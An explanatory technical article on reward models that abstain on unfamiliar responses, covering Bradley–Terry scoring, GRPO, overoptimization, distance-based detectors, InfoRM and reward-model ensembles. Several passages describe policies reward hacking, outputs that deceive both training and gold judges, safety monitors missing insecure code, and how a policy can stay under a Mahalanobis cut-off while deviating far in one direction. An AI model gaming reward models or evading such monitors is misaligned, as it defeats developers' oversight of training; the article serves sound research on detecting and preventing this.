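# Reward models that abstain on unfamiliar inputs, and how policy optimization can use their abstentions

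## How reward models steer training, and why unfamiliar responses are a problem

A reward model is a learned evaluator that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good the response is. AI developers use these numbers in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each one, and shifts toward the outputs that received higher rewards. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Some reward models are networks with a single numerical output, while others are language models instructed to grade responses, usually called "LLM judges".

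Reward models are most reliable on inputs that resemble their training data. Policy training tends to push the policy toward responses unlike that data. The reward model still scores these responses, but the scores become close to guesses, and nothing in the numbers shows this. One remedy is to let the reward model abstain by returning ⊥ instead of a score when a response looks too unfamiliar. However, the algorithms that train the policy require a number for every response.

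### From comparisons to scores

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed that an AI system learn what to achieve from users' feedback and separately learn how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. They listed poor performance outside the training distribution among the known weaknesses of the machine learning this would rely on.

The feedback usually consists of comparisons. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives it in its modern form. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂),

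P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. With a lead of 1 point, the higher-scoring response is chosen about 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2 points, about 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the data, where y₁ is the response the labeller chose. This loss is near zero when the chosen response scores far higher, and large when the rejected response scores higher.

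Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged. Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the fit either. The data therefore do not determine where zero lies, and developers set it by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shifts the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations average 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead sets the average score of the untrained policy's responses to 0. For an LLM judge that grades from 0 to 9, zero is the worst grade. None of these zeros means "no opinion", so a 0 written in place of a missing score would be treated as a real score.

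### From scores to updates

Training then repeats a short cycle. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy's parameters a little. In policy-gradient methods, the change that a response y contributes is proportional to

A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), with A(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x).

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The baseline b(x) is a reference score for the prompt, and A is the advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

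Subtracting a baseline b(x) that does not depend on the sampled response reduces noise in the update without changing its average. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising some lowers others, and ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The baseline term therefore averages to zero too. Without a baseline, scores of 101, 102 and 103 push up the probability of all three responses, and the best one gains on the others only over many samples. With a baseline of 102, the best response becomes more likely and the worst less likely right away.

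Where does the baseline come from? Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt and lets the group supply its own reference. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of response i as

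Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

GRPO's advantage is how far a response scored above or below its group's average, divided by the group's spread. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which stops rewarding a change in a response's probability once that change exceeds a set fraction.

If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Adding 100 to all four scores does not change the advantages, which suits a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary. If the last score were 2 instead of 6, the third response's advantage would rise from 0 to 1.41, even though its own score would still be 3. Each advantage depends on every score in the group, so a missing score affects the advantages of the other responses too.

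Many training runs add a leash, the KL penalty. The quantity to maximize becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

Here E is an average over prompts and the policy's responses, and π₀ is a fixed reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL grows as the policy gives its responses much higher probabilities than π₀ does, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The InstructGPT recipe subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO usually includes it as a separate term in the objective. The penalty is the standard protection against the policy moving toward responses on which the reward model fails, but developers use it less than they used to. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent training reports that omit it,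 and Lambert notes that many adaptations of these methods for reasoning models also leave it out.

### Why training leaves the data behind

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two ways an input can be unfamiliar. In prompt shift, the prompts differ from those in the reward model's training data. In response shift, the prompts are of the same kind but the responses come from a different source. Reward models become less accurate under such shifts. A developer can limit prompt shift by choosing prompts carefully. Response shift is harder to avoid because each update changes the policy that produces the responses, while the reward model usually stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in evaluation, where every new release of a system changes the outputs that a fixed judge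 has to assess.

Training moves the policy toward responses that score high, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, the share of a gain in score that reflects a real gain in quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is real.

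That is disappointing but not yet dangerous, because true quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as the score rises. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then lengthen its answers past the point where extra length helps.

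They measured this in an experiment that later work has copied many times. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held back a tenth for testing. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose and then fell, the pattern they named overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

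R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here d is the distance that the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to each setting (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimized further before the decline, and training on more comparisons also helped. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance, although the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings. They expected failures on unfamiliar outputs to be the main cause of the decline, but this is an interpretation of the curves, and they did not measure it separately.

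How far can a policy safely go, then, for a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit in a simplified model. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the gain in true reward is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain distance only more data can raise this ceiling, and it does so slowly: doubling the comparisons extends the useful budget K by about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2). The reason bears directly on abstention. In their model, a response that appears in no comparison has an expected reward equal to the overall average, so the data give no grounds for choosing it. Real reward models do generalize from one response to similar ones, which blurs that boundary. Still,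 the predicted square-root-of-log M shape fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

LLM judges have not removed the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with training judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When these judges gave a grade directly, most policies reached the maximum grade of 9 from their training judge, but their grades from the gold judge eventually collapsed. Larger training judges delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Other training judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before grading. The gold judge also rated the resulting policies highly, but inspection showed that they had found outputs that deceived both judges.

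Picking a judge by its test accuracy is risky, because agreement on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how well the judge will score responses that no policy has yet produced. In that study, a 14-billion-parameter judge with written rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more on held-out data than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3 on the same agreement scale), but the policy trained against it still collapsed.

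### How a judge's errors reach new questions

Overoptimization curves show that quality falls, but not what the policy has learned from the reward model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced what policies learned in 814 training runs. Their policies, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only where the policy was right more than half the time.

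Errors about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, and on new questions the gap was 3 points. Errors about a kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the Llama policy answered correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the policy was asked about 187 other such capitals that it had known before, and it replied "I don't know" to 98% of them. It still knew most of the capitals it refused to name, and got 94% of them right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

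The judge gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 0.96 probability of being correct. The answer still received no reward, because Yue and Vance had raised the judge's threshold to about 0.98 to teach caution. To check the cause, they copied a judge's verdicts at a more lenient threshold and edited only those twelve verdicts by hand. The trained model refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

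The questions were not chosen to be unfamiliar to the judge, and Yue and Vance did not establish whether the effect carries over to long, open-ended answers. But the hand-edited verdicts caused the same damage with no judge involved, so the mechanism does not depend on why an evaluator errs. A reward model that misjudges one unfamiliar kind of response could shift the policy's behaviour across all responses of that kind, in either direction.

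### Uncertainty and abstention each come in two forms

A reward model's predictions can be uncertain because it was trained on too little data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels would reduce it. Predictions can also be uncertain because labellers disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and collecting more of their judgments would measure their disagreement more precisely without reducing it.

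Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a predicted preference of 50% can mean either that people are evenly divided, which the model may have learned from thousands of comparisons, or that the model was trained on nothing like either response. Aouad and colleagues separate the two in their mathematics by treating the number of comparisons, M, separately from the noise in each label. Label noise changes a constant in the gain they can guarantee, whereas too few comparisons cap the gain even when every label is perfect. Abstention on unfamiliar inputs should depend on the lack of data. A detector that responds to disagreement among labellers would drop contested questions, no matter how many labels the developer had bought for them.

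The word "abstention" is also ambiguous, because either the policy or the evaluator can abstain. Yue and Vance's policy abstains when it outputs "I don't know", and the judge still returns a verdict on the rest of its output. An evaluator abstains when it returns no score for the policy's answer, which may be very good. For example, *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a filter that removes responses from training when several judges disagree about them. The paper acknowledges that this filter could discard a case in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. An evaluator can also score "I don't know" with full confidence, since it is a response like any other. A designer who confuses the two kinds of abstention and treats a missing score as a bad grade may teach the policy to abstain as well.

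A developer who wants a reward model to abstain has to decide when it should do so and how the optimizer should handle an abstention (⊥). The formulas for the advantage all require a value for r(x, y). When there isn't one, the developer can substitute a number, skip the response, assume the worst case or get another judgment. Each choice can move the policy toward unfamiliar responses or away from them.

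## Measuring unfamiliarity by distance from the training data

To abstain on unfamiliar responses, a reward model must measure how unfamiliar each response is. One way is to represent the response and the training examples as points in the same space and compute how far the response is from the training examples.

### From a response to a distance

Detectors measure this distance using the network's internal representation of the text rather than its wording, because two answers can mean the same thing and share few words. As a language model processes a prompt and response, each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token (a word or part of a word). Many reward models compute their score from the last layer's vector for the last token. This vector, written e here and often called an embedding, typically has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with thousands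 of dimensions.

The developer runs the training examples through the network and records the mean μ of their embeddings and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)).

The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. If two uncorrelated dimensions have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, the point (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of √(9/4) = 1.5 from the mean, and the point (0, 1.5) has a distance of √(2.25/0.25) = 3. The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance (1.5 versus 3), but it is more unusual because the training data vary much less in its direction.

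In many dimensions, even ordinary points lie far from the mean. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in k dimensions, D² averages k, so a typical response in 128 dimensions has a distance of about 11. Only a distance well above the usual range suggests that a response is unfamiliar.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing such detectors in reinforcement learning, lists two weaknesses of Mahalanobis distance: it is sensitive to errors in the estimate of Σ, and it assumes that the data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Estimation error is a serious problem for large models, because with thousands of dimensions Σ has millions of entries. The assumption about shape matters when the data form clusters. Suppose half the training points lie around −5 on a line and half around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. A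 new point at 0, where there are almost no training data, has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while a point at the centre of either cluster has a distance of 0.98.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by dropping the ellipse. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, use the average distance from e to its K closest training points n₁, …, n_K:

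(1/K) · Σₖ ‖e − nₖ‖, with K = 25.

The point at 0 now scores high because its closest neighbours are several units away, but the developer must store the training embeddings and search them for every response. Roschewitz and Glocker kept at most 50,000 embeddings.

They used this distance to estimate how accurate image classifiers would be on new, unlabeled data. Their rule counted an image as misclassified if its distance exceeded that of 99% of familiar images, whatever the classifier's confidence. Across 13 tasks, adding the rule to an existing method reduced the error of the accuracy estimates by a median of 27% compared with the best earlier method. This improvement suggests that the classifiers were not usually right about distant images.

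### Responses that are almost familiar

A policy changes in small steps, so the first unfamiliar responses it produces still look much like the training data. Mahalanobis distance is weakest on such inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explain why by writing the squared distance as a sum over independent directions:

D² = Σ_d (l_d² / λ_d),

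where l_d is the deviation along direction d and λ_d is the variance there. They tested whether an image classifier's embeddings could separate its familiar photographs from photographs of other kinds of objects. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance and hardly at all in the rest. But the remaining directions contributed a large part of the sum and drowned out the difference.

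Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, applies to data sorted into classes. It subtracts a background term:

D_k² − D₀².

D_k is the distance to class k, and D₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The detector's score is the smallest value of D_k − D₀ over all classes. Directions that carry no information about the classes contribute about equally to both distances, so they cancel. On the photographs, subtracting D₀ raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing gives 50%.

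The gain was larger on requests to a virtual assistant, from 75% to 92% with embeddings from a general language model. After fine-tuning on the task, both versions reached about 98%. Reward models are fine-tuned too, so the correction may help them little. Still, plain distance was less stable during training. In a genomics experiment, its AUROC fell from 66% to 53% even as the classifier became more accurate, while the relative version improved.

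Reward-model data usually have no classes, and with a single Gaussian the two terms cancel. A simplified version avoids this by computing the background term from only the diagonal of Σ, which ignores correlations between dimensions. In a 52-billion-parameter model, a detector of this type, fitted only to requests for help, distinguished these from harmful requests with an AUROC of about 85%. Adding ten examples of harmful requests raised the AUROC to 94%.

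Plain Mahalanobis distance still does poorly on some tests. On an image benchmark in *MahaVar* (2026), its average AUROC was 66.9%, compared with 80.3% for a score computed from the classifier's outputs and 82.8% for Mahalanobis++, a refined version of the distance. The details of the distance and the embedding can therefore matter more than whether the score is a distance.

### Why distance can predict reward error

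Distance is useful for abstention only if the reward model tends to score distant responses less accurately. For a reward model with a linear last layer, one can derive a link between distance and scoring error.

Let the score be r(e) = θᵀe, where θ holds the last layer's weights, and keep the rest of the network fixed. In the Bradley–Terry formula, comparison i provides information about θ only through dᵢ, the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Adding up these differences gives a matrix

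M = Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ,

which is large in directions where the compared responses often differed. (The M in the limit by Aouad and colleagues was a number of comparisons.)

Now suppose that true weights θ* exist and that the learned weights θ̂ are close to them, in the sense that Δ = θ* − θ̂ satisfies ΔᵀMΔ ≤ B for some constant B. Results of this form are standard in the theory of learning from comparisons. The error in the score of a response is Δᵀe, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

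|Δᵀe| = |(M^½ Δ)ᵀ (M^(−½) e)| ≤ √(ΔᵀMΔ) · √(eᵀM⁻¹e) ≤ √B · √(eᵀM⁻¹e).

The factor √(eᵀM⁻¹e) is the last-layer uncertainty of the response. Suppose the two responses differ by one unit along the first axis in 400 comparisons, and by one unit along the second axis in 4 comparisons. M then has 400 and 4 on its diagonal. A response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.05, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.5.

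This uncertainty is epistemic in the strict sense, since four times as many comparisons of the same kind would halve it. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves dᵢdᵢᵀ unchanged, so the factor does not depend on which responses labellers preferred or whether they agreed.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, connect this factor to Mahalanobis distance. If the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, then dᵢdᵢᵀ averages 2Σ. With N comparisons, M ≈ 2NΣ, and

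√(eᵀM⁻¹e) ≈ D(e) / √(2N).

Under these assumptions, Mahalanobis distance is proportional to the largest possible error in the score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also estimates reward uncertainty from last-layer embeddings.

The independence assumption is doubtful because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Whatever their embeddings share because of the prompt cancels in dᵢ, so variation between prompts increases Σ but adds nothing to M. A direction can therefore look familiar by Mahalanobis distance even though no comparison has provided information about it. Using M directly avoids this problem.

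The derivation of both formulas assumes that the true reward is a linear function of e. If e omits something that affects quality, the calculated uncertainty can be tiny even when the score is badly wrong.

### An early baseline on reward models

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how unfamiliar inputs affect a reward model's accuracy. They used a public reward model trained on English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred summary fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when the responses were translated, but only to 70.3% when the prompts were. The larger drop came from shifting the responses, which is the kind of shift that policy training causes.

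They also scrambled the texts by inserting, deleting or replacing random words at increasing rates. When the responses were lightly scrambled, accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence, but under heavy scrambling confidence dropped too and matched accuracy again. Overconfidence was therefore worst just outside the training data, the region a policy reaches first during optimization.

Their detector, the energy score, uses output scores and not distances, so it also works when a reward model's internals and training data are secret. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, it is

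−log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

and a high value counts as unfamiliar. The detector performed poorly. Catching 95% of the translated responses meant flagging about 71% of normal ones too, so a reward model that abstained on this basis would leave most ordinary responses unscored.

The formula also has a drawback in policy training. Training drives reward scores up, and the energy score falls as they rise. A response that exploits the reward model to get a very high score would therefore look more familiar than one that doesn't exploit it.

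### InfoRM: distance in a compressed representation

Miao and colleagues tested distance during policy training itself. Their reward model, InfoRM, has a bottleneck between the language model and the score. An encoder turns each response into a Gaussian distribution over a short vector s of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network g computes the reward from a random draw of s. Training maximizes

log σ(g(s₁) − g(s₂)) − c · (KL₁ + KL₂),

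where response 1 is the one the labeller chose. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. Each KL term measures how far a response's distribution over s lies from one standard Gaussian that is the same for all responses. Storing information about a response in s increases its KL term, so it pays to keep only the features that help predict preferences. In their tests, c = 0.1 worked best.

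They then computed μ and Σ from the starting policy's responses, before reinforcement learning, and measured how far the trained policy's responses were from those. This is the distance from the starting policy, not from the reward model's training data. The two distances match if the responses compared in the training data came from the starting policy, as the theoretical argument assumes. In the main experiments, however, the comparisons came from Anthropic's public datasets, and the starting policies had been trained on a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

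To find exploited rewards, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses that were highly repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Across 15 datasets and four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's normal responses. Ordinary distance and cosine distance did not separate the two groups in the setting where the researchers compared the measures. The compressed representation also mattered, because outliers in a standard reward model were not reliably exploitative. Developers therefore cannot expect the same detector to work if they just add it to an existing reward model.

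To monitor training, they tracked the share of responses that were farther from the training data than 99% of the starting policy's responses should be under a Gaussian model. With a standard reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Using the rise as a signal to stop training gave a better policy than training to the end.

InfoRM never abstains. It uses the distance as a penalty, and the policy maximizes the average of

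r(x) − γ · D(x),

where x is a prompt with the policy's response and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value was again 0.1. Like a KL penalty, this keeps the policy near its starting point, but it ignores changes in wording that do not affect s. The table gives GPT-4's verdicts for Llama 2 policies, as percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row.

| Comparison | Helpful prompts | Harmless prompts |
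|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against a standard reward model | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 |
| InfoRM with distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM with distance penalty against InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

"Harmless prompts" here are those from the dataset that tests whether a model avoids harm. Replacing the standard reward model with InfoRM improved results substantially on both helpful and harmless prompts. Adding the distance penalty helped little on helpful prompts but more on harmless ones, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still exploited the reward to some extent. With Llama 3, however, a standard reward model with a KL penalty slightly beat InfoRM alone on harmless prompts, winning 27.3% of comparisons and losing 25.1%.

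InfoRM also produced fewer outliers, but this is weak evidence for the penalty because the outlier count uses the same distance that the penalty reduces. The win rates are a separate check, although they also rely on GPT-4 rather than people.

### Where distance fails

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests distance on safety classifiers. Like many reward models, these are language models with a small output layer trained on labelled text. The researchers kept seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data and set each detector to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the classifier alone caught 38.8% of the new misbehaviour on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%, and also adding a language model's prediction error on the text raised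 it to 45.7%.

The gain is modest, and it came with more false alarms. On safe conversations translated into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none, while the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Distance does not distinguish harmful inputs from harmless new ones. The points μ + v and μ − v are equally far from the mean μ, even if one is an excellent answer and the other an exploit. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. This fix takes little work once someone has noticed the new kind of input and checked that it is harmless. But during policy training, new kinds of responses can appear at any update, and some may be improvements the developer wants.

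The opposite failure occurs when an embedding leaves out the feature that makes a response bad. In the same tests, the classifier caught none of the answers containing insecure code, and with Mahalanobis distance added it caught only 1.8%. The embeddings of familiar conversations mostly lay along a single line from safe to unsafe. Feng and colleagues explain that a network can give inputs the same embedding if their differences did not matter in its training data. If a secure and an insecure program have the same embedding, no distance formula can separate them.

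Embeddings that combine more tokens and layers make some shifts easier to detect. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged the vectors of all tokens and all layers instead of using one vector from the last layer. At a 95% detection rate, the average false-alarm rate fell from 17.4% to 3.1%. Most of the gain was in detecting changes in style, length or source. When the topic was new but the style stayed the same, AUROC rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% on news articles. Feng and colleagues, however, found that the last token's vector worked better for their classifiers than an average over tokens.

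InfoRM's compression removes irrelevant variation, which makes known kinds of exploitation easier to detect. But it keeps only the information that helped predict past preferences, so it may miss a new kind of failure that depends on a feature that made no difference in past comparisons.

Distance can reveal where data are lacking but not where they are misleading, so it misses some errors well inside the familiar region. If labellers consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, more comparisons would reinforce this mistake in the reward model and make confident wrong answers look more familiar.

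Finally, the policy can learn to evade the detector. If distance lowers the reward, training favours responses that score high and stay close to the training data, including those that the reward model overrates. Mahalanobis distance combines deviations over many directions, so a response can deviate far in one direction and still count as familiar. For a Gaussian in 128 dimensions, a cut-off that 1% of ordinary responses exceed is D² ≈ 168. If 127 directions contribute their usual total of 127, the remaining direction can contribute 41, so a response can lie 6.4 standard deviations out in a direction that raises its reward and stay below the cut-off. A reward model that abstains above the cut-off creates the same incentive whenever abstention lowers the policy's reward.

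InfoRM's win rates suggest that this did not undo the benefit of the penalty in those experiments, where each policy trained for only one pass through the prompts. Longer or stronger optimization would be a harder test. A second detector, built on a different representation and not used in the reward, could show whether the responses are staying familiar or the policy is only learning to pass the first detector.

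## Measuring uncertainty by disagreement among reward models

A developer can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and measure how much their scores for a response differ. The models tend to agree when the comparisons are enough to determine the score, and can disagree otherwise.

### Why the scores spread out

The reason is easiest to see in the linear score θᵀe from the section on distance, with weights θ that start at random values. Training does not change the weights in directions where the compared responses never differ, so each model keeps its own starting values there.

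Suppose the comparisons often differ along one axis and rarely along another, and three models end up with the weights (2.0, 0.5), (2.1, −0.8) and (1.9, 1.2). They score a response at (1, 0) as 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and a response at (0, 1) as 0.5, −0.8 and 1.2. The usual uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation of the K scores,

u(x, y) = √( Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) ),

where r̄ is their average. It is 0.1 for the familiar direction and about 1.0 for the other.

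Contested questions do not widen this spread: after thousands of evenly split labels, every member scores the two responses about equally.

### Putting the members on one scale

Raw scores cannot be used directly in this formula, because each member's scores have their own arbitrary zero point, which may differ from prompt to prompt. If one model scores two responses 1 and 2, and another scores them 11 and 12, the models agree completely about which is better and by how much, but the standard deviation of their scores is 7.1 for each response.

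Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small term to each member's loss:

η · (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))², with η = 0.01.

The term pulls the two scores in a pair toward opposite values, so that zero lies midway between them. Both models in the example would then give scores of −0.5 and 0.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same term and warns that developers often overlook it.

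The term acts only on training pairs, so the members' zero points can still differ on new prompts. Their scores may also be on different scales. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract a constant from each judge's scores and divide by another, using responses set aside to estimate both. They point out that this doesn't remove any offset specific to one judge and one prompt, which then counts as disagreement. When there are several responses to the same prompt, as in GRPO, a developer can remove that offset by subtracting each member's average score over those responses.

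*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) avoids the problem by measuring the spread of predicted preference probabilities, in which the offsets cancel. But probabilities barely change once the score lead is large. Leads of 5, 7 and 9 correspond to probabilities of 0.993, 0.999 and 0.9999, so members with quite different scores look almost unanimous. A policy that raises scores moves into this region.

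### What an ensemble costs

The reward models in an ensemble can differ in all their trained weights or only in the last layer, and they need less memory and compute the more they share. Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random output layer and fine-tuned the whole network. They trained each copy on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight. This is a full ensemble, so every network has to be stored and run separately.

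Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the language model and learns a small correction to its weight matrices, written as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the original. Each ensemble member has its own set of corrections. A shared backbone takes even less memory and compute: one language model computes the embedding, and several small output layers, called heads, each turn it into a score.

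A Bayesian last layer extends this idea from a finite set of heads to a distribution over heads. It approximates the distribution of a linear head's weights after training by a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, H is the matrix M from the section on distance plus a small constant on the diagonal. The standard deviation of the score across heads drawn from this Gaussian is √(eᵀH⁻¹e). So for linear heads on a fixed embedding, disagreement and last-layer distance are nearly the same quantity.

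| Method | What differs between members | Storage | Language-model runs per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Everything learned | K models | K |
| Separate fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and output layer | K models | K |
| LoRA adapters | Adapters and heads | One model, K adapters | K |
| Several heads | Heads | One model, K heads | 1 |
| Bayesian last layer | No separate members | One model, one matrix | 1 |

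Storing the weights of ten 2-billion-parameter reward models at 16-bit precision takes 40 GB. A single such model with ten linear heads on its 2,048-dimensional embedding takes about 4 GB, because the heads add only 20,480 parameters. Adapters also save memory, but they don't save running time, because policy training must still query each adapter for every response, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* notes.

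In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), three reward heads on one backbone performed about as well as three separate reward models, all with 1.3 billion parameters. Each policy was trained on the lowest of its ensemble's three scores and evaluated by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold-standard model. The shared backbone was fine-tuned along with the heads and needed one pass through the data, compared with three for the separate models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads did.

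### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

Gleave and Irving found early on that disagreement within a fine-tuned ensemble is a weak signal of its error. They used a trained model to supply the labels, so that the label probabilities were known, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, and adding members raised it only modestly. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model.

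Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news without contradicting the article.

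On familiar data the 25 models were nearly interchangeable. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more under optimization. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. Comparing models that differed only in fine-tuning seed therefore revealed about half as much overestimation as comparing models with different pretraining seeds. Reinforcement learning also lowered the correlation between the models' rankings, most of all under a weak KL penalty, so disagreement rises as a policy moves away from familiar data.

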